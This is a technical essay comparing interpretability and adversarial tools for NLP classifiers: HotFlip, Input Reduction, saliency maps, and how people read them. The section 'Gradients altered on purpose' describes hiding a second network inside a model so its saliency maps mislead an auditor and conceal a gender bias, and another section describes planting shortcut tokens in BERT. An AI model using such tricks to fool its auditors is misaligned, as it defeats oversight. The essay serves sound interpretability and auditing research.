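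AllenNLP's Input Reduction removes the token with the smallest gradient at each step, whereas the original method removes the token with the lowest importance, measured as gradient times embedding. AllenNLP's default beam width is 3, compared with 5 in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

If "smallest" means the smallest norm, the measure the toolkit uses for its saliency maps, the search ignores the sign of each word's importance. It then can't distinguish words that count against the prediction, which the original method removes first, from words that support it equally strongly.

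On the toy classifier, the original rule reduces "not a boring film" to "not", but a search that uses gradient norms could reduce it to "a". All four words have the same norm, so the norms don't determine which to remove first. The search could remove "boring", then "not", then "film", with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the label would stay positive throughout. A reader might think the two results explained different classifiers.

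TextAttack's version of Input Reduction deletes each word separately and ranks the words by the effect on the model's output, without using gradients. It ranks them only once, then tries deleting them in that order. For a 300-word review, this takes at most about 600 runs of the model, with up to 300 to rank the words and up to 300 to test the deletions. Recalculating exact scores after every deletion would take about 45,000 runs. However, the single ranking can become outdated as the search deletes words.

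The search tries to maximise a score. With n₀ words in the original text, n words left and a probability p for the label, TextAttack calculates

score = (n₀ − n)/n₀ + p/n₀

up to a maximum of 1, and gives a score of 0 to any text whose label has changed. Deleting one more word adds 1/n₀, and p/n₀ can never exceed 1/n₀, so a shorter text always beats a longer one. Confidence only decides between texts of equal length. For the toy review, deleting "film" scores 0.477 and deleting "boring" scores 0.387, because the remaining texts have probabilities of 0.909 and 0.550.

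Unlike the original, TextAttack uses the dataset's correct label in this score and skips any text that the model misclassifies. It therefore can't be used to find the words that led to a particular mistake, which is one of the better uses of Input Reduction.

TextAttack also protects stop words, which affects the output more than anything else in the recipe. Every stop word in the original text remains in the reduced text, whether or not the prediction depends on it. Common stop lists include "not", so the search can remove only "boring" and "film" from the toy review "not a boring film". It removes both, leaving "not a".

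TextAttack would also reduce the SNLI examples from the previous section differently, because it can't delete stop words. Feng and colleagues reduced "there are vehicles" to "are", but TextAttack can delete only "vehicles", which leaves "there are". They reduced "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing", but TextAttack would have to keep at least "is", "on" and "the" as well. This constraint, not the model, makes TextAttack's reduced inputs longer than the averages in the original paper, so a stop word in the output isn't evidence that the model used it. Removing the constraint brings the results closer to those of the original method.

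The constraint makes more sense for HotFlip, which has to preserve meaning, than for Input Reduction, which doesn't.

LIT's documentation doesn't list Input Reduction among its built-in methods. It does list Ablation Flip, which deletes words to change the prediction rather than preserve it. Ablation Flip is therefore closer to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label, and it needs neither gradients nor an embedding table. HotFlip was already in LIT in 2020, and PAIR's *Releases* lists new generators for deleting or flipping tokens in version 0.4.

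Ablation Flip looks for words whose deletion changes the predicted label, while Input Reduction looks for words that are enough to produce it. In "not a boring film", both methods single out "not", because deleting it makes the label negative and keeping only that word leaves the label positive. In "a great film", Input Reduction returns "great", but Ablation Flip returns nothing, because even a blank review scores 0.3 and no deletion can make the label negative. Ablation Flip can return nothing even when some words mattered, either because the classifier favours the same label by default or because several words each support the prediction and the search did not delete enough of them.

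A developer can add Input Reduction to LIT as a custom generator, a Python class that takes examples and returns altered ones. LIT can't run any such method if it has only a model's stored predictions, because each edit requires a new prediction.

The main differences are these.

| Tool and method | How it chooses an edit | Constraints | Search | Access needed | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
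| AllenNLP HotFlip | Largest gradient norm, then best estimated replacement | Skips punctuation and special tokens; no token changed twice | Greedy, until the label changes | Gradients and embeddings | Original text, altered text, new label |
| TextAttack HotFlip | Replacement with the best estimate | Similarity of 0.8, same part of speech, at most two words, no stop words | Beam of 10 | Gradients and embeddings | Both texts, with changed words in colour |
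| LIT HotFlip | Replacements that change the label | As few tokens as possible | Looks for minimal sets | Gradients and embedding table | New examples to compare with the original |
| OpenAttack HotFlip | First substitute that works | Skips a list of protected words | Left to right | Predicted label | Altered text |
| AllenNLP Input Reduction | Smallest gradient | Prediction must stay the same | Beam of 3 | Gradients | Original and remaining words |
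| TextAttack Input Reduction | Least effect when deleted | Correct label must stay the same; no stop words deleted | Greedy, ranked once | Probabilities | Both texts, with changed words in colour |
| LIT Ablation Flip | Deletions that change the label | None listed | Selective deletion | Model output | New examples to compare with the original |

A paper that uses one of these tools should therefore name the tool and its version and list any changed settings. "We ran HotFlip" could mean a gradient search that doesn't check whether the meaning is preserved, a strictly limited search that often has no candidates, or a synonym search that doesn't use gradients.

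### What appears on the screen

AllenNLP Interpret shows a HotFlip result as two lines of text and a label. In one published example, the first line is a favourable review that ends "I would recommend it to anyone!" The second line replaces "anyone" with "inadequate", and the label below says that the prediction has changed to negative. Readers can easily find the swap and see that the new sentence is ungrammatical. The display doesn't show the other candidate words, how close they came to being chosen, or the first-order estimate used to make the choice.

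For Input Reduction, the toolkit shows the words that remain. A display can also show the whole sentence with the deleted words struck out, which makes it easier to see where the remaining words came from. But the reader can still read the deleted words and may use them to infer a meaning that wasn't in the model's input. Showing only "not" represents the reduced input more accurately than showing "not" followed by three struck-out words.

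The toolkit can show saliency maps of the same prediction, which colour each word by its importance, calculated in one of three ways. The simplest uses the gradient at the original text. SmoothGrad adds small random noise to the embeddings several times and averages the gradients, so that one unusual point has less influence. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from an input whose embeddings are all zero to the real text.

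*AllenNLP Interpret* describes taking the L2 norm of each word's gradient for all three saliency methods, so no score is negative. A simple gradient map made this way would colour every word in "a great film" equally strongly.

LIT lets the user choose between the gradient norm and the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, and can show several maps together. Unlike the norm, the dot product can be negative, so these maps can also show words that count against the prediction. LIT also has integrated gradients, which in its usual form multiplies the averaged gradient by the embedding:

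IGᵢ = eᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∇z(αe) dα

eᵢ is the embedding of word i, e is all the embeddings in the text, and α runs from 0 for the blank input to 1 for the real one. These are the scores for "not a boring film" in the toy classifier, which labels it positive.

| Word | Gradient norm | Gradient times embedding | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 3.93 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| a | 3.93 | 0 | 0 |
| boring | 3.93 | 2.0 | 0 |
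| film | 3.93 | −0.1 | 0 |

The three maps would look quite different even though they describe the same prediction. Integrated gradients gives "boring" a score of zero because the word lowers the model's score on the first half of the path, where the negation is still weak, and raises it by the same amount on the second half. The integrated gradients scores add up to 1.9, the difference between this review's score of 2.2 and the blank review's 0.3. Gradient-times-embedding correctly gives the effect of deleting each word on its own, but those effects add up to 5.7 because deleting either "not" or "boring" removes their combined effect.

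LIT's fourth option, LIME, doesn't need gradients. It runs the model on many copies of the text with random words removed, then fits a linear model to the outputs and uses the linear model's weights as importance scores. This is slower, and PAIR warns that the scores can be noisy for long texts unless the user increases the number of copies.

The user can also choose which label a map explains, whereas AllenNLP Interpret's maps always explain the predicted label. For a review classified as negative, the maps can show which words support "negative" or which would favour "positive". The choice matters when there are three or more labels, because words that count against one label may support only one of the others.

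The main strength of LIT's display is comparing examples. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a browser page made of separate modules, including a data table, a text editor, predictions and saliency maps. When a user edits a sentence and selects "Add and Compare", LIT keeps the original as a reference and duplicates the relevant modules, so the predictions and saliency maps for both sentences appear side by side. LIT also records which original each edited example came from, and the user can page through the pairs.

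Examples from HotFlip and Ablation Flip fit into the same system. A user can run HotFlip on a selection of reviews, add the altered versions to the dataset, then examine one pair or calculate the model's accuracy on the whole group. This helps because adversarial demos often present one striking example without showing how often the same thing happens. In 2020 the page could handle about 10,000 examples at once.

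Differences between the saliency maps for a pair of texts can be ambiguous. A word may change colour after a swap because the model treats it differently, or because the gradient is larger across the whole new text. The changed prediction is firmer evidence than the colours because it comes from running the model on both texts.

Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that LIT needs more code than AllenNLP Interpret for some methods. LIT accepts models from any framework that Python can call, so the developer must write the code that returns gradients and embeddings. Integrated gradients also requires the model to accept altered embeddings as input. AllenNLP Interpret can access gradients and embeddings directly, but only in models that use AllenNLP.

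TextAttack has the plainest output of the three. It prints the labels before and after the attack, followed by both texts, with the changed words in colour. This suits a run over hundreds of examples, where a person mainly needs the success rate and looks at only a sample of the results. AllenNLP Interpret and LIT can also run their methods from a script, without the visual display.

In all three tools, the user normally sees an attack after it has finished. *A Visual Analytics Framework for Adversarial Text Generation* (Laughlin, Collins and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that involves the user while the attack is running. The attack uses an evolutionary search, which keeps altering the most promising texts, and a dashboard shows its progress. The user can correct swaps that damage the grammar or meaning, with suggestions from the system. The paper demonstrates the system with word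 swaps on a sentiment classifier. The user's corrections deal directly with invalid swaps, but a person has to spend time on each text, and the success rate depends partly on that person's skill.

### Which tools still have support

AI2 has stopped developing AllenNLP to focus on newer projects, according to its *AllenNLP Library* page. In the final notice, the maintainers promised to answer questions and fix bugs until 16 December 2022, but not to add features or update the software AllenNLP depends on. They also asked for a volunteer to maintain the Interpret component because there was "no alternative to it". LIT already offered HotFlip and saliency maps, so this was an exaggeration, but it was roughly true of gradient-based Input Reduction with a visual display.

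The project page for *AllenNLP Interpret* still advertised live demos in January 2026, more than three years after support ended. The demos may no longer work, so a new user shouldn't rely on them. Users can run the demo's code on their own computer, but by default this starts only the web interface and sends every request to AI2's servers. To avoid this, the user has to start each model separately. The library may also need old versions of Python and PyTorch, because AI2 has not kept it compatible with newer ones.

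TextAttack is still available as a package and had reached version 0.3.10 by May 2024, according to its *Releases* page. The listed changes are mostly small, such as a bug fix for an attack that imitates typing errors. One change disabled the automatic tests "while compute issues are resolved". The two recipes may still work, but a trial on a few texts is sensible before a large experiment, especially since Dyrmishi and colleagues had trouble with HotFlip on BERT-based models.

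LIT's latest release is version 1.3.1, from 20 December 2024 (Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, 2024). Almost two years later, ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp*, a package index page, still lists it as the latest and counts 6,641 downloads in the most recent month. The project's own description, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, calls it "under active development by a small team". That seems inconsistent with the gap since the last release, though developers can change the code without publishing a new version.

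The newer parts of LIT are mostly for language models that generate text. They colour each part of a prompt by its influence on a chosen part of the output, and the user can switch between tokens, words, sentences and paragraphs. Without extra code, they support only Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2, which are all old by 2026. For classifiers, HotFlip and Ablation Flip are still the relevant tools. Ablation Flip is easier to connect to a new model because it needs only the model's output.

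## What the displays reveal and when they mislead

A saliency map, a HotFlip swap and a reduced input each give different information about a prediction. A saliency map shows where the output is sensitive to small changes in the embeddings. HotFlip finds a replacement that changes the label, and Input Reduction finds words that are enough to keep it. Users can easily misread all three as showing which words made the model predict the label.

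The three displays can disagree even about a three-word review. For "a great film" in the toy classifier, a map of gradient norms colours all three words equally, the swap that lowers the score most replaces "a" with "not", and Input Reduction returns "great". The word "a" is the best place to put a negation, but it isn't the reason for the positive label.

### What a colour stands for

If words are coloured by gradient norm, a strong colour means that a small change to the word's embedding in some direction would change the output quickly, though there may be no other word in that direction. Colouring by gradient times embedding shows the estimated effect of deleting the word, and the word may count for or against the label.

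With SmoothGrad, a strong colour means that the output is sensitive throughout a small neighbourhood of the text and not just at one point. (On the toy classifier's score, SmoothGrad makes no difference. The gradient is a linear function of the embeddings, so the noise averages out.)

With integrated gradients, the colour depends on the baseline, the supposedly uninformative input where the path starts. There is no agreed baseline for text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists several options, including all-zero embeddings, the average embedding, and the model's token for an unknown or masked word. The choice can change the map completely. These are the scores for "not a boring film" in the toy classifier, using two of those baselines.

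| Word | Zero baseline | Average-embedding baseline |
|---|---|---|
| not | 1.90 | 1.47 |
| a | 0 | −0.35 |
| boring | 0 | 1.25 |
| film | 0 | −0.43 |

Both columns are correct. The average embedding in this vocabulary is (0.02, 0.2), so a baseline of four copies already contains most of a "not". Compared with that baseline, "a" lacks some negation that would have raised the score, so it gets a negative number even though the word does nothing. Readers need to know the baseline to tell what the colour on "boring" means.

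### What the AllenNLP examples establish

The best-known displays of these methods come from *AllenNLP Interpret*. In its HotFlip example, replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" changes the label of a favourable film review from positive to negative. The result is certain only for this sentence, and it doesn't show that "anyone" was helping to keep the label positive. Deleting "anyone" would test that, because if the label stays positive, the change comes from "inadequate".

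"Inadequate" is a negative word, so a classifier should give it some weight. But if the word outweighs the rest of the review even when it has nothing to do with the film, the model is relying on a shortcut. To test for this, a developer could add the word to a few hundred favourable reviews without applying it to the film ("after an inadequate lunch, I saw a wonderful film") and count how often the label changes. The same sentences with "late" in place of "inadequate" would be a control.

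In the Input Reduction example, which uses a model that tags names, the words "in downtown" were enough for the location tag, "at" for the organisation tag and "named" for the person tag. *AllenNLP Interpret* presents "in downtown" as a decision rule. This goes beyond the evidence, because the model may rely on something else when it has the whole sentence, such as recognising the place name.

A better test of how the model uses the phrase "in downtown" is a sentence where the phrase comes before an organisation's name, such as "In downtown Microsoft has two offices", than one where it comes before an invented name. It would be easy to compare how often the model tags invented names as locations after "in downtown" and after more neutral phrases, but a difference wouldn't prove that anything is wrong, since a person would also guess that an unfamiliar name after "in downtown" is a place.

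The saliency example uses BERT to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who "rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". BERT gave "nurse" a probability of 47.1%, "woman" 16.4% and "doctor" 10.0%. The map highlighted "her" and "emergency", and *AllenNLP Interpret* concludes that BERT used both words to predict "nurse".

This is the weakest of the inferences, because the map shows gradient norms, which don't indicate whether "her" raises or lowers the probability of "nurse". Changing "her" to "his" and running BERT again would show how the word affects the ratio of "nurse" to "doctor" in this sentence, currently 4.7 to 1. To show a general gender bias, a researcher would have to repeat the swap over many sentences and occupations. "Emergency" is a fair clue to a medical job, though it doesn't obviously favour nurses over doctors.

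*AllenNLP Interpret* also lists some findings from its live demos without saying how often they occur. One is that an entailment model predicts contradiction when the hypothesis contains "politics". This could be the same kind of artefact as "nobody" in SNLI, and a good first check would be to count how often "politics" appears under each label in the training data. Testing the model itself requires examples whose correct label is known. For instance, the premise "two senators argue about politics" entails the hypothesis "two people are talking about politics". Replacing "politics" with "sport" in both sentences doesn't change the correct label, so a model that predicts contradiction only for the original pair is reacting to the word.

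In another demo, a sentiment model wrongly labelled a text positive because of the phrase "tony hawk style". A developer can delete the phrase to see whether the error goes away, then add it to other negative reviews to see whether the model mislabels those too.

Colours work less well for the remaining demo, in which a question-answering model relies on words that the question and the passage share. A score for each word can't show this overlap, because it is a relation between two texts. Jia and Liang's misleading sentences, which repeat much of the question's wording, test for this reliance more directly.

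### A map that changes after one deletion

A saliency map describes one text, and the map for a nearly identical text can be very different. Feng and colleagues give an example from SQuAD, where a paragraph reports that Death Wish Coffee won a free commercial in a contest run by QuickBooks. The question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" They coloured the question by leave-one-out importance at every step of Input Reduction. After the search deleted "contest", "advertisement" was the most important word. After it deleted "QuickBooks", then the least important word, "advertisement" became the least important remaining word and was deleted next.

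A poor gradient estimate can't be the cause, because Feng and colleagues calculated these scores by actually deleting each word. The cause is interaction between words. When word j disappears, the importance of word i changes by

g(xᵢ | x) − g(xᵢ | x₋ⱼ) = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ) − f(x₋ⱼ) + f(x₋ᵢⱼ)

where f is the probability of the original label and x₋ᵢⱼ is the text without either word. Word j is unimportant if f(x) and f(x₋ⱼ) are about equal, but the other two terms can still be far apart. Feng and colleagues call this low first-order and high second-order sensitivity.

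The toy classifier behaves this way on "not great, boring film", which scores 0.2. Deleting "not" raises the score only to 0.4, so a map would leave "not" almost uncoloured. But the deletion reverses the sign of the importance of both "great" (from −2 to 2) and "boring" (from 2 to −2).

Each map is accurate for its own text. As Feng and colleagues point out, a map can be read as a list of weights that the model adds up only if the model actually computes a weighted sum. Researchers working on images had found similar shifts by searching for small changes that would alter the map but not the label. Here the shift appeared without such a search, though a single printed question doesn't show how common these shifts are.

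### Gradients altered on purpose

A developer can also deliberately make the gradients misleading, for example to get a biased model past an outside auditor. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* does this by adding a second network's outputs to the classifier's. The second network gives every label about the same output, so it hardly affects the predictions. But its gradients are very large at words the developer has chosen. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, these large gradients outweigh those of the real classifier.

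A function that ripples can be almost constant and still very steep. For example, 0.01 sin(1000x) always stays between −0.01 and 0.01, yet its slope reaches 10.

To train the second network g, the researchers minimised

−λ Σ aⱼ − H(g(y | x))

where aⱼ is word j's share of the total importance in the text, using absolute values of gradient times embedding. The sum covers the chosen words, and H is the entropy of the network's output. The first term makes the gradients large in the right places and the second keeps the output uninformative. The weight λ was 1,000.

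The developer can then hide the second network by merging it with the classifier. Each weight matrix in the merged model has the classifier's weights in one corner, the second network's in the opposite corner, and zeros elsewhere. The two halves run separately until the model adds their outputs. The merged model is the same size as BERT-large, a standard model, and runs on the same code. Shuffling the rows and columns would make the pattern harder to spot, although the researchers did not study concealment in detail.

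The merged sentiment model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of texts, and its accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.2%. The drop was larger for question answering, where F1 fell from 85.2 to 83.3. But the saliency maps changed drastically. The chosen words in this version were stop words, and the table shows how often a stop word received the highest score before and after the merger.

| Saliency method | Sentiment | SNLI | SQuAD |
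|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 13.9% → 97.2% | 5.1% → 79.2% | 12.1% → 40.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 12.5% → 95.5% | 4.9% → 72.1% | 12.8% → 40.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 10.0% → 10.0% | 4.0% → 3.9% | 7.9% → 13.6% |

Integrated gradients was hardly affected. The paper attributes this to the method giving identical scores to any two models with identical outputs, but plain gradients have that property too, and they failed. A more likely reason is that integrated gradients adds up slopes along a long path, where ripples mostly cancel. For example, the function 0.01 sin(1000x) can't change by more than 0.02 between any two points, however steep it is between them. SmoothGrad also averages slopes, but over a small neighbourhood, which evidently wasn't enough.

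Integrated gradients is also vulnerable. When the researchers first fine-tuned the sentiment classifier to make its own gradients small, a stop word ranked highest in 46.7% of the integrated gradients maps.

Input Reduction and HotFlip were also affected. With a beam of three, the share of reduced inputs containing only stop words rose from 12.8% to 49.5% on sentiment and from 5.2% to 43.3% on SNLI, but only from 0.4% to 0.8% on SQuAD. With the large gradients on the first word instead, HotFlip needed two swaps for 31.4% of the sentiment examples, close to the 31.7% that had needed only one before.

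These edits are still genuine, because the merged model does give the reduced inputs the same label and HotFlip's final text does change its prediction. The manipulation affects which edits the search finds and how long it takes. A user would be wrong to conclude that the remaining stop words are the most important ones, but Input Reduction does not justify that conclusion for an unmanipulated model either. Replacing the gradient with exact leave-one-out importance should remove most of this effect, because the outputs have barely changed. The paper makes a similar point about LIME and Anchors, which are unaffected because they use only outputs.

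The most worrying experiment involved a classifier that decides whether a biography describes a surgeon or a physician. The researchers encouraged a gender bias by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians in the data. In the gradient maps, gendered pronouns received 15.2% more importance than the average word before the merger and 55.9% less after it, so an auditor using the maps would probably have missed the bias. The second network, trained for sentiment, worked here without changes. With integrated gradients, the pronouns stood out both before the merger (42.7% above average) and after it (53.9%).

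All this is a worst case, and the paper gives no evidence that any developer has done it. An auditor who can run the model can guard against it by simply swapping "he" and "she" and comparing the predictions.

### Finding planted shortcuts

Saliency maps can also disagree when nobody has tampered with the model. Bastings and colleagues used LIT to explain one BERT prediction about a film review that contained the word "eastwood". The gradient norm ranked it highest, gradient-times-embedding and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who wanted to know whether the classifier associates famous names with a label could find support for either answer.

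Choosing the map that looks most sensible doesn't help, because the model's reasons may not be sensible. Bastings and colleagues instead trained models whose reasons they knew. They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real training examples, and gave each altered example the label that the tokens dictated. The altered examples made the training set 20% larger. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

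- a single token that determines the label
- a token that determines the label only if a second token is also present
- two tokens whose order determines the label

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. A faithful saliency map should therefore give the planted tokens the highest scores. Precision is the share of planted tokens that the map ranks in the top one or two places, depending on how many tokens the shortcut has. These are the results for sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

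| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 95% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| Gradient times embedding | 100% | 92% | 29% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100% | 83% | 29% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients, unknown or mask token | 100% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 100% | 85% | 98% | 77% |

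No method was best for both models. Some researchers had dismissed the gradient norm because it has no sign, but it was nearly perfect on BERT. On the LSTM, it typically found only one token of a pair. Gradient-times-embedding showed the opposite pattern, working better on the LSTM than on BERT. The results also depended on details that papers often leave out. For example, averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking their norm reduced precision to below 50% on every dataset.

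AllenNLP's norm-based maps are therefore a reasonable choice for BERT and a poor one for LSTMs. The original Input Reduction scores words by gradient times embedding, so it has the reverse problem. On BERT, it might try to delete a planted token early. The label check would block that deletion only if the remaining words favoured the other label, in which case the search would stop with most of the text still there.

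Bastings and colleagues trained each model once, so small differences in the table mean little. A planted token is also a much stronger clue than most natural ones because it always determines the label. A method that finds it may therefore still miss subtler shortcuts, though one that misses it is unlikely to find them.

### How people read coloured words

Even if every score is right, people may misread the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 review sentences with words in shades of red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so they had no connection to the words' meaning or length.

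The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But people also rated longer words higher, up to about eight letters, and words in long sentences lower. They rated strongly positive or negative words as more important than neutral words of the same shade, which suggests they were partly rating what mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter.

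That participant's reasoning could lead a developer to dismiss the very problems a map is useful for finding. If a classifier really relies on a full stop, the developer needs to notice it, but people tend to discount clues that they wouldn't use themselves.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected ratings in all three studies. The effect of emotional words appeared only in the first, so it is less certain. Long words probably look important because they have a larger coloured area, and replacing the colours with bars of equal width removed the effect. Adjusting the shades to cancel the predicted errors worked less well, because it stopped ratings from drifting during the experiment but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

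The colours of neighbouring words also affect how people rate a word, though the exact effect varied between studies. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate words in Wikipedia sentences. In one experiment with random shades, a strongly coloured word on the left raised the rating of the next word if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York". If the words were unrelated, the contrast lowered the rating. With real saliency scores, neighbours on the right had the clearer effect within phrases.

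Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should score single words at all. LIT's newer maps for generated text partly address this by letting the user group tokens into sentences or paragraphs. Grouping removes the boundaries between words, but the user then can't see when the model relies on one word as a shortcut.

### Whether colours help people predict a model

People can misjudge individual words and still learn something useful about a model from its saliency maps. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 173 people and classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are about 60% accurate at this task, compared with nearly 90% for BERT, so participants had few preconceptions about what the model should use.

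Participants first guessed the model's label for each review. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model would change its label, without changing what the review said about the hotel. They could see the model's new confidence after each edit. Most groups also saw coloured words during the 20 training reviews, but nobody saw them during the ten test reviews. These are the results for BERT.

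| What participants saw in training | Correct guesses | Labels changed in training | Labels changed in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Colours from a linear model that imitates BERT | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same colours plus a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. Arora and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal that reached the same conclusion for five explanation methods on text. Participants in that study complained that they had forgotten what they learned by the time of the test. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by putting a test review after every two training reviews, but still found no clear improvement.

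Integrated gradients helped people change labels while the colours were on the screen, but not once the colours were removed. Participants did use the highlights, making between 32% and 49% of their edits to the top fifth of coloured words, depending on the method and the kind of edit. However, they didn't learn anything that carried over to new reviews.

The list of 40 words was much more effective. It came from a simple linear model trained to copy BERT's predictions on about 13,700 extra reviews, and showed the 20 words most strongly associated with each label. A saliency map shows where the model is sensitive in one review, so a person would need to remember many maps to work out which words matter generally. The list shows those words directly. A developer could also average saliency scores over a dataset, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but users of a demo usually look at one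 sentence at a time.

### Checking an edit by running the model

Word edits are easier to check than colours because anyone with access to the model can test them. If HotFlip changes "anyone" to "inadequate", the user can submit the new sentence and see the new label, and can do the same with a reduced input. To check a shade of red, the user must first decide what it predicts. Gradient-times-embedding predicts roughly how much deleting the word will lower the output. The gradient norm predicts the effect of a tiny movement in embedding space that corresponds to no actual text.

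Such checks can be useful by themselves. The control group in Arora and colleagues' study had no colours, only the model's response to their edits, and changed 12.4% of labels in the test, about as many as the group trained with integrated gradients. But a successful check shows only what the model does with one text. It doesn't show that the label should have stayed the same or that the word matters in other texts, and another edit might have worked just as well.

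Checked edits are also the basis of counterfactual explanations, which show how a text would have to differ to get another label. HotFlip can produce them, but its sentences are often awkward, as in "recommend it to inadequate". *FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them instead. The method picks out the important words with saliency scores, and the language model rewrites the text with those words as a guide. The method then runs the classifier on each rewrite to check that the label has changed, and uses the successful rewrites as worked examples in the prompt for further ones. Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed three existing methods.

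They also found a strong correlation between the faithfulness of the saliency scores and the quality of the counterfactuals. This suggests using a saliency map to choose which edits to try, as HotFlip does with the gradient. Using the map this way also reduces the risk from misleading scores, since a bad score leads to a failed rewrite instead of a false explanation. But the main measure of quality was how often the label changed, and a language model can change the label by turning a good review into a bad one. Such a rewrite is a legitimate counterfactual, but it may not reveal much about the classifier if every word is different. A one-word swap leaves less doubt about what caused the change, even if the result is ungrammatical.

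Text generated by a language model is harder to check because it has no single label. When LIT colours the parts of a prompt that influenced an answer, the user can delete a strongly coloured sentence and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. Generating a new answer is a less reliable test, since many models give different answers to the same prompt.
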